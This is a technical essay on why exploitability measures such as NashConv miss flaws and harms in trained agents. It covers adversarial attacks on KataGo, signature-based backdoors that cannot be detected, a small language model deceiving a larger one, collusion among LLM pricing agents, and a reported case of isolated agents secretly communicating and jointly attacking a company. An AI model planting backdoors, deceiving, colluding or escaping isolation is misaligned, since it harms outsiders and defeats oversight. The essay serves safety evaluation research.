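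Two adversaries trained against the final network differed even more. At 4,096 visits, one levelled off at a win rate of 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, while the other won 59% of its games. A researcher who trained only the first would have seen a long plateau and underestimated the network's exploitability.

The weakness has become rarer since then. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the developer says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the features that decide whether a ring survives can combine in too many ways for added examples to cover.

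The published win rates are also for networks that KataGo has since replaced. According to KataGo's training site, self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August 2026. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the switch removes the flaw, but only new attacks on the current networks can show whether it does. The site's ratings don't test this because they come from games among KataGo networks, which may share the flaw.

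### How long a search would have had to run

In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, a search with a limited budget could also have missed a strategy. The hiders were locking away the ramps by about 110 million episodes, but the seekers only found a way around this, by riding on boxes, at 380 million. If the team had frozen the hiders at 110 million episodes and trained new seekers against them, the seekers would have needed 270 million episodes at the pace of the original run, about two and a half times the hiders' training up to that point. An exploiter budget of 14% of that training, which was enough against KataGo, would have been about 15 million episodes.

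The budget needed to find box-riding could have been lower or higher. Frozen hiders are easier to beat than hiders that keep adapting. But Baker and colleagues found that each new strategy pushed the other team to develop the next one, and seekers facing a single fixed defence would not get that sequence of challenges. Starting from the existing seekers, which could already use ramps, would probably have saved time. Still, the researchers could not have known which budget was large enough before anyone had thought of box-riding.

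The measured size of a search for a best response also depends on the unit. The adversary trained against KataGo used 14% as much compute as KataGo but played less than 2% as many games, because games against an opponent that searches deeply take much longer to play.

Exploits can also appear early. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. In their game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth ten points to the player with the winning hand and one point to the other. The players send each other a message, then both propose how many coins to take.

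The small model did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its advantage kept growing. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model went along. A search that stopped after 40 steps would probably have found no exploit.

Piche and colleagues then ran the same kind of search against models trained with *Advantage Alignment*, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's gains. In results averaged over eight runs, the learner found no exploit and became cooperative instead. This failure is more informative because the same kind of search had succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B.

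In separate matches, agents trained to be greedy earned slightly more than the Advantage Alignment agents they played, 30.0 points per round to 26.2. But two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other averaged 41.6 points each. Switching to the greedy strategy was therefore not a profitable deviation, because the greedy agent outscored its partner but earned less than it would have by cooperating. Piche and colleagues tested robustness only against particular opponents and claim no worst-case guarantee.

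### Flaws that no efficient search can find

In the ten-move game, the frozen policy only has to store whether every move so far has matched the losing sequence. Someone who can read that memory could find the sequence within 40 trials, because the memory changes at the first wrong move. For other policies with memory, even reading the entire program may not be enough to find a losing sequence.

Suppose the opponent's moves turn 100 switches on or off. The frozen policy records all the settings and, after the last move, checks them against a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". It loses if all the conditions hold and wins otherwise. The conditions are public, but the switches can be set in more than 10³⁰ ways.

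Computing the best-response payoff against this policy means deciding whether any setting meets all the conditions. This is the *satisfiability problem*, and an efficient method for solving every case of it would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution (it would prove that P = NP). If they are right, no efficient method can compute the best-response payoff against every policy with memory, or even reliably tell a policy that never loses from one that a perfect opponent always beats.

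The argument depends on the policy having memory. If the policy reacted only to the current position, and the game had few positions, an exploiter could find a best response by working backwards from the endings. Here the exploiter must also track everything the policy remembers, and the number of possible memories doubles with each switch.

This result is about the worst case. Many satisfiability problems with far more than 100 switches are easy in practice, and the argument does not show that training tends to produce the hard ones.

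A dishonest trainer, however, could create a hard case on purpose by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that lets whoever planted it change the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives two constructions for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The two constructions rely on different assumptions.

The first uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model changes its output when its input contains a valid signature. Testers who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs would have to forge a signature to see this change, which cryptographers assume no efficient method can do. Testers who can read the program might notice the step that checks signatures.

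The second construction withstands even a full inspection of the model's weights and training data. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The construction depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies only to particular algorithms, which learn from randomly generated features of the input.

The signature method would carry over to any game in which the opponent has enough choice of moves to encode a signature, although neither construction is about agents that play games. In Go, a player chooses each early move from roughly 300 points, so each move can encode about eight bits, and a 512-bit signature would take about 65 moves. An exploiter without the key could train for any realistic length of time and still find a gain of zero, while the trainer could use the key to win any game it chose.

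Self-play gives an agent no incentive to learn a signature check unless someone tampers with the training, so this concern applies mainly to agents that somebody else trained. For those agents, it also matters who controlled the training, and playing against them cannot reveal this.

### What a failed search supports

A failed search can make an exploit much less likely, although no search of this kind can rule out every exploit. Suppose someone initially thinks an agent has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If each search has a 50% chance of finding the flaw when there is one, five independent failures lower the probability of a flaw to 3%. If each search has only the 9% chance from the ten-move game, five failures lower it to 38%.

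Nobody knows the right percentage for a real agent. Planting weaknesses provides an estimate, but only for the kinds of weakness people think to plant. Searches are also rarely independent, so five similar exploiters may provide little more evidence than one. Most of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained ended up attacking rings, even when they started from a network that had not yet learned to do so.

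A different kind of search can find weaknesses that a learned exploiter misses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent does badly instead of training an opponent to beat it. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of promising solutions instead of improving a single best one. It needs no gradients or training, so it is unlikely to get stuck in the same way as a learned exploiter.

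Access to a network's internals can help too. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. Large differences appeared in a few channels of one layer, and training against the ring attack changed the same channels. Such comparisons could help developers check whether they have repaired a flaw or only hidden it. But the team already knew what to look for, so the result does not show that inspection would have found the weakness.

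Attacks also came to need more compute, which is encouraging. At 4,096 visits, an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days beat the undefended KataGo 97% of the time. After nine rounds of attack and defence, an adversary trained for 7,337 GPU-days won only 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute. During the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so this route may be slow.

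Tseng and colleagues define an agent's *training-compute robustness* as the least compute that any method would need to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this quantity, but failed attacks set no lower limit, since a better method might succeed with less compute. Even a steady rise in the compute that successful attacks use therefore describes only the attacks people know how to run.

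A failed search shows only that the methods used found no exploit at the given budget. For example, a team might report that six exploiters (two algorithms with three random seeds each) trained with 15% of the agent's compute and found no gain above 0.01. The team should also state that the exploiters could query the agent's action probabilities but not see its weights. This result does not show that an attacker would need more than 15% of the agent's compute, let alone that no exploit exists. Only a valid upper bound can rule out larger gains.

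### Debate as a safety argument

This distinction matters when a safety argument depends on training having reached an equilibrium. In AI *debate*, a two-player zero-sum game, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the other debater can expose the lie.

A result that holds at equilibrium applies to a trained model only if training has brought the model close enough to equilibrium. A safety argument based on debate therefore needs a claim that training has succeeded, as well as claims about the debate's rules and judge.

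*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) presents such an argument as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It divides a main safety claim into smaller claims and requires developers to address *defeaters*, reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

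One way to estimate exploitability in debate is to train an exploiter, a second debater, to beat a frozen one in front of the same judge. A low estimate would be evidence that training has succeeded, but the exploiter might have missed a winning strategy, such as a misleading argument that the judge would accept and the frozen debater could not rebut. There are far more possible arguments than the million sequences in the ten-move game, and if the judge only announces a winner, the exploiter gets no reward for an argument that almost works.

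A search result can also go out of date. KataGo's first defence stopped the original adversary completely but failed once that adversary had trained for longer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after it is developed, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life. A debate safety case would need new searches whenever the model changes or someone develops a stronger exploiter.

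## Harmful behaviour that a truly low value does not exclude

Suppose a team has computed NashConv exactly, without missing any strategy, and the value is close to zero. Then no player can increase its own reward by much by changing its policy alone. Whether this limits harm depends on who would be harmed.

Low exploitability or NashConv directly limits harm in a two-player zero-sum game where the harm is the opponent's gain. Suppose an agent guards a bank's accounts against fraud, and the bank loses exactly what a fraudster wins. By the zero-sum guarantee, a NashConv of at most ε means that no fraudster wins more on average than the game's value to the fraudster plus ε, as long as the agent's policy stays fixed and the game includes every move a fraudster could make.

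Even when exploitability is truly low, the value of the game may be a large loss for the agent. If perfect play loses $500 a day on average, an agent at equilibrium loses that much too. The guarantee covers only the average, so a single theft could be much larger.

Debate does not meet the condition, although the debaters' payoffs add up to zero. A false verdict harms the people who rely on the judge, and they are not players.

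### Two sellers who keep prices high

Two sellers set prices in each period. While both charge a high price, each earns 1 per period. A seller who undercuts the other earns 1.8 once, but from then on the other charges a low price and each earns 0.5 per period. The discount factor is 0.95, so each period's profit counts for 5% less than the previous one's.

- Keeping the price high is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20.
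- Undercutting is worth 1.8 + 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1.8 + 9.5 = 11.3.

Neither seller gains by undercutting, now or later, so NashConv is 0. The buyers pay the high price in every period, but NashConv does not include their losses. It is also 0 if both sellers always charge the low price, so it cannot distinguish the outcome that harms buyers from the one that doesn't. Adding the buyers as players would not change this, because a buyer who cannot influence the price already does as well as it can by choosing whether to buy, so its deviation gain is also 0.

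The high price lasts only if the sellers care enough about the future. With these payoffs, undercutting is profitable when the discount factor is below 8/13, or about 0.62. The result also depends on treating the game as repeated. In a one-period version, each seller could gain 0.8 by undercutting, and NashConv would be 1.6.

### Testing learned prices for best responses

Economists usually use *collusion* only for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether algorithms learn to collude without instructions or communication. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. Two simulated sellers each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's two prices,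 which gave 225 situations. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the sellers' profits ended about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The researchers then froze one seller's final policy and calculated the other's best response. In 50.5% of the 1,000 sessions, both sellers were playing best responses in the situations that came up. Across all sessions, sellers gave up an average of only 0.2% of their payoff by not playing a best response. Selecting only the equilibrium sessions would not have helped buyers, because profits in them were 85.4% of the way to the monopoly level, slightly more than the 84.9% across all sessions.

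The sellers also priced roughly competitively when collusion could not work, either because they had no memory and so could not punish a price cut, or because they heavily discounted future profits. This suggests that the high prices did not simply result from a failure to learn.

However, Q-learning needs about a million periods in this market, according to Frick (2026) in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. If prices changed every hour, that would take more than a century. Frick instead used soft actor-critic, a method that learns prices with neural networks, and ran it for 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. On average, profits ended up about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

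To test for best responses, Frick froze both policies and forced one seller to undercut for a single period. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and when it was profitable, it usually raised the seller's discounted profit by 1% or less.

Such small gains do not show that the sellers were close to equilibrium. Frick gives the example of a price cut that raises profit by 20% for one period and goes unpunished. With a discount factor of 0.95, that adds only 1% to total discounted profit. But if the rival never reacts, the seller could undercut in every period and gain 20%. A one-period test can therefore greatly understate the deviation gain. The calculation by Calvano and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every policy the seller could use.

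Frick cites some evidence from real markets, a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. Margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. This fits the idea that high prices depend on how both sides react. It does not show whether the stations were playing best responses, because checking that would require access to their pricing software.

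Some learning methods do not usually lead to collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude, and finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that both theory and laboratory experiments find collusion harder to sustain with more firms. Calvano and colleagues also saw less collusion with three or four sellers, though it remained substantial.

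### Language models as sellers

Language models can also keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested them in a market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price in this market.

The outcome depended on what information the models received. Models given the full history of both sellers' prices, which set a new price every period, kept prices high when playing copies of themselves. Models given only summaries of their own results, which updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price.

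In a second market, where the products differed, Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary had the largest effects. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

Bichler and colleagues also recorded the models' stated plans. Models with the full history sometimes rejected a price cut that would have raised profit immediately, on the grounds that the rival would respond with lower prices later. The sellers in the worked example follow the same reasoning, though the researchers caution that these stated plans may not reflect how a model makes its decisions.

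They report NashConv only for the ordinary learning algorithms. Two sellers using an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum and had a NashConv of 217 profit units, compared with at most 7.1 in 25 of the 28 markets. High prices can therefore come with a high NashConv, which means the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. For the language models, the results show high prices but not how close the sellers were to equilibrium.

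*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Fish and colleagues asked whether language models reach such prices without instructions to collude. An auditor who read only the instructions could miss this behaviour. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors should also examine how a company deploys its models, including what information the models receive.

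The most direct test for harm to outsiders is to measure it. For prices, one can compare the average price with the competitive and monopoly levels, which takes little computation but requires a model of demand and costs. To find out whether punishment keeps prices high, one can force one agent to cut its price and watch how its rival responds over the following periods.

A price comparison would miss other kinds of harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without any agreement between them. Someone has to decide in advance which outsiders to consider and what could harm them.

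### Groups that gain by acting together

In a three-player game, each player can name another player or nobody. If two players name each other, they get 1.5 each and the third gets 0. Otherwise, all three get 1. When nobody names anyone, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, so NashConv is 0. But any two players could gain 0.5 each by naming each other, at the third player's expense.

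In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, no group of players can change their policies together so that every member gains. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand only joint changes that would last because no smaller group within the coalition would then want to break away. The outcome where nobody names anyone is neither kind of equilibrium, because a pair can gain by changing together and neither member could then do better than 1.5.

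Strong equilibrium and coalition-proof equilibrium differ in the prisoner's dilemma. When both players defect, both could gain by switching to cooperation together, so mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium. But each would then want to defect again, so mutual defection is coalition-proof. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) points out that the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium and that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

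They therefore propose a measure, *coalition exploitability*, that can be low without being zero. It is the largest average gain that any coalition could obtain:

coalition exploitability(π) = max over coalitions S and joint actions a_S of (1/|S|) × sum over i in S of E[uᵢ(a_S, π₋S) − uᵢ(π)].

|S| is the number of players in the coalition, and π₋S is the policies of the players outside it. Using the average means assuming that members can share their gains, which affects the result in the naming game.

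| What the players do | NashConv | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody names anyone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 name each other | 0 | 0.75 |

The second outcome is a strong equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 already get the maximum and have no reason to switch, but its coalition exploitability is higher. If player 1 switched to player 3, player 3 would gain 1.5 and player 1 would lose nothing, for an average gain of 0.75. Player 3 could therefore pay player 1 to switch.

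No outcome in this game has a coalition exploitability below 0.5. The payoffs always add up to 3, so the two players with the lowest payoffs get at most 2 between them, and they could get 3 by naming each other.

In experiments on randomly generated games, Liu and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms reached policies with much higher coalition exploitability than necessary. When they considered only coalitions of one or two players, coalition exploitability rose as the games got larger.

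METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case of agents acting together. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, and as a group they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The case is an example of joint action, not a measurement of exploitability.

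### A pairwise test

Testing pairs is the simplest extension of a best-response calculation. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines a *t-strong* equilibrium as one where no coalition of up to t players can make all its members better off. A pairwise test corresponds to t = 2:

1. Freeze every policy except those of two players.
2. Train two exploiters together in those seats, with their average payoff as a shared reward.
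3. Record the gain of each member as well as the average. If the players cannot make payments to each other, a deviation in which one of them loses is not a realistic threat, so repeat the search with the smaller of the two gains as the target.
4. Freeze the new pair and calculate each member's ordinary deviation gain. If either could gain by breaking the agreement, it may not last. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) discusses a version of strong equilibrium that counts only joint deviations that pass this check.

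With ten players, there are 45 pairs to test instead of ten individuals, and 1,013 coalitions of two or more. Each test is also harder, because two players with 100 actions each have 10,000 joint actions. One exploiter can control both players if they can share everything they observe. Otherwise, each must act on its own information state, and working backwards from the end of the game no longer guarantees the best joint policy.

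Players' behaviour can harm outsiders even when the result is low. In the pricing example, two sellers who charge the low price could double their profits by jointly switching to the high one. If no other pricing pattern earns them more, coalition exploitability is zero for the high price and positive for the low one. Training sellers to minimise it would therefore favour collusion.

Someone has to decide which coalitions are desirable. Liu and colleagues show that minimising coalition exploitability in a prisoner's dilemma raises the players' combined payoff from 0.4 to 1.0. This is good if nobody else is affected, but sellers could make the same gain at their customers' expense.

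### Harm that costs the agent nothing

An agent may be able to cause harm without changing its reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per parcel and can take three routes. Taking the road causes no damage. The garden is just as fast, but crossing it causes 1 unit of damage. The playground is slightly slower, which lowers the reward to 0.98, and crossing it causes 5 units of damage.

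The robot's deviation gain is zero whether it always takes the road or always crosses the garden. Training therefore does not favour the road, and an entropy bonus would push the robot towards using both routes equally often. Searching for a best response does not expose the problem, because an exploiter looks only for a higher reward and none is available.

The test for this kind of harm is a search for the most harmful policy that keeps nearly all of the reward. Let h be the expected harm, and let ε be the largest loss of reward to consider. With the other players' policies fixed, the search is

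maximise h(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) subject to uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(π) − ε.

| Largest loss allowed per parcel | Most harmful policy | Harm per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the garden | 1 |
| 0.01 | Garden and playground equally often | 3 |
| 0.02 | Always the playground | 5 |

For a robot that earns a reward of 1 per parcel, allowing a 1% loss of reward triples the possible harm. A team that accepts an exploitability of 0.01 should therefore search for the most harmful policy with at least that tolerance, because the worst policy at zero tolerance may be much less harmful.

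In a large game, one can train an agent on its ordinary reward plus λ times the harm it causes, then adjust λ until the loss of ordinary reward is close to ε. Eight steps of bisection on λ take eight training runs for each seat. In the example, the agent prefers the playground once λ exceeds 0.005. Its loss of reward jumps from 0 to 0.02 at that value, so reaching a loss of 0.01 requires mixing the two policies.

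The search requires a formula for harm, and writing one may be the hardest part. The result will not include any harm the formula leaves out. As with the search for exploiters, failing to find a harmful policy does not show that none exists.

The result describes what the agent could do with almost no loss of reward, not what it does. Low exploitability is more reassuring if even the most harmful policy causes little damage. If the possible damage is large, the next step is to measure how much harm the trained policy causes in ordinary episodes.

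### The worst outcome for a given exploitability

The search above changes one agent's policy and keeps the others fixed, so it would miss harm that requires several agents to change, such as collusion between sellers. One can instead search for the most harmful behaviour of the whole group that still has low exploitability.

Liu and colleagues solve the opposite problem by calculating the highest total payoff the players can reach when none could gain more than ε by switching to a fixed action. Because the players may coordinate their choices, ε limits the gain from coarse correlated deviations rather than NashConv. In a small game, the calculation is a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of each combination of actions. Expected harm is also a weighted sum of these probabilities, so replacing total payoff with expected harm in the program gives the most harmful outcome.

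Even ten players with five actions each have about 9.8 million combinations of actions. Liu and colleagues describe a faster method for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. But they prove that finding the best outcome at ε = 0 is NP-hard in several standard types of game, including congestion games such as choosing between roads, so no efficient method is likely to work for all of them.

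For repeated games like the pricing example, the actions would have to be complete policies, so the full calculation is possible only in the smallest cases. A practical substitute is to train all the agents several times, with a larger bonus for harm each time, and measure the exploitability of each result. Each bonus size requires a full training run and a new set of exploiters.

### Situations that rarely come up

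Even when the reward penalises a harm, a rare harm may add very little to exploitability. Suppose a robot meets a person in its path once in 100,000 episodes and fails to stop. The designers subtract 100 points for a collision, and stopping loses no points. The robot's deviation gain is 100/100,000 = 0.001, far below a threshold of 0.02. The penalty would have to be 2,000 points for this failure alone to reach the threshold.

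The rare branch in matching pennies barely affected NashConv for the same reason. Some situations have no effect at all, because they arise only if two players depart from their policies at once. A policy that plays a best response in every situation, including those that never come up, meets a stricter standard called *subgame perfection*. (In games with hidden information, the standard also has to specify what players believe in situations that play never reaches.)

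The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained rarely met this standard. Their average loss was 0.2% in the situations that came up but 1.8% across all 225 situations. In Frick's tests, no pair of frozen policies settled into a price cycle in ordinary play, but about half did after a forced price cut, though the cycles were small and died out.

The remedy is to start test episodes in the rare situations. In ordinary play, a team would need about 100 million episodes to see the robot meet a person 1,000 times. If the simulator can start with the person already in the way, 1,000 episodes are enough. The team can then report the harm and the deviation gain for that situation separately.

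Compiling the list of situations takes the most work. People can write down the emergencies they expect, and methods such as MADRID can search for others where the agent does badly. In games with hidden information, the simulator also has to sample the hidden part of each situation with the right probabilities. If the trained policies never reach a situation, their behaviour does not determine these probabilities, so it is best to test several assumptions about them.

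### Changes after training

An exact value applies only to the specified game. Suppose that after training, players of rock-paper-scissors can also choose "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against the old equilibrium policy, well wins two thirds of the time and loses one third. Exploitability rises from 0 to 1/3, although the policy has not changed.

The solution is to add the new actions and recalculate the value. Each expected change requires a new evaluation and possibly retraining, since the old network has no output for the new actions. Giving an agent a new software tool may change the game in this way.

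New partners can change the outcome even when the rules stay the same. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites studies that found collusion fragile, and discusses tests of pricing algorithms that had not trained together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other. Likewise, in the worked example, a seller with a discount factor of 0.5 values keeping the high price at 2 and undercutting at 2.3, so it would undercut.

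In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, a language model with the full price history behaved very differently with different rivals. One rival followed a simple rule, raising its price after a sale and lowering it after a period without one. In an illustrative run, the model matched this rival's price from the third period on, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. Against the coin betting learning algorithm, the model kept its price high for about 200 periods while the rival priced just below it. The model then stopped, and both prices fell. The rival earned 71% of the combined profit.

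A new partner can also make an agent's behaviour more harmful. Models that saw only summaries of their own results competed when they played copies of themselves. But when a similar model that updated every period faced one that kept its price high, it learned to raise its own price to slightly below the other's.

Testing agents with new partners means pairing each one with many others and measuring both payoffs and harm. Bichler and colleagues did this for seven ordinary learning algorithms, which made 28 pairings, including each algorithm with itself. They ran each pairing ten times, for a total of 280 runs of ten million periods each. Twenty algorithms would require 210 pairings.

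NashConv also leaves out how a deviation may change what the other players go on to learn, because it compares payoffs while their policies stay fixed. For example, a seller who undercuts a learning rival may gain now but teach the rival to charge less. Accepting a loss now may instead teach the rival to raise its price.

One can account for this by treating the rival's learning rule as part of its policy. The exploiter then plays against a rival that learns throughout each episode and starts over in the next. This can require a great deal of computation. In the markets Bichler and colleagues studied, algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. If each episode lasted that long, training an exploiter for 10,000 episodes would take at least a billion periods.

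If the agent keeps learning after deployment, each update produces a new policy with its own exploitability and potential for harm. The team would have to repeat the tests after every substantial update or switch off learning between tests.
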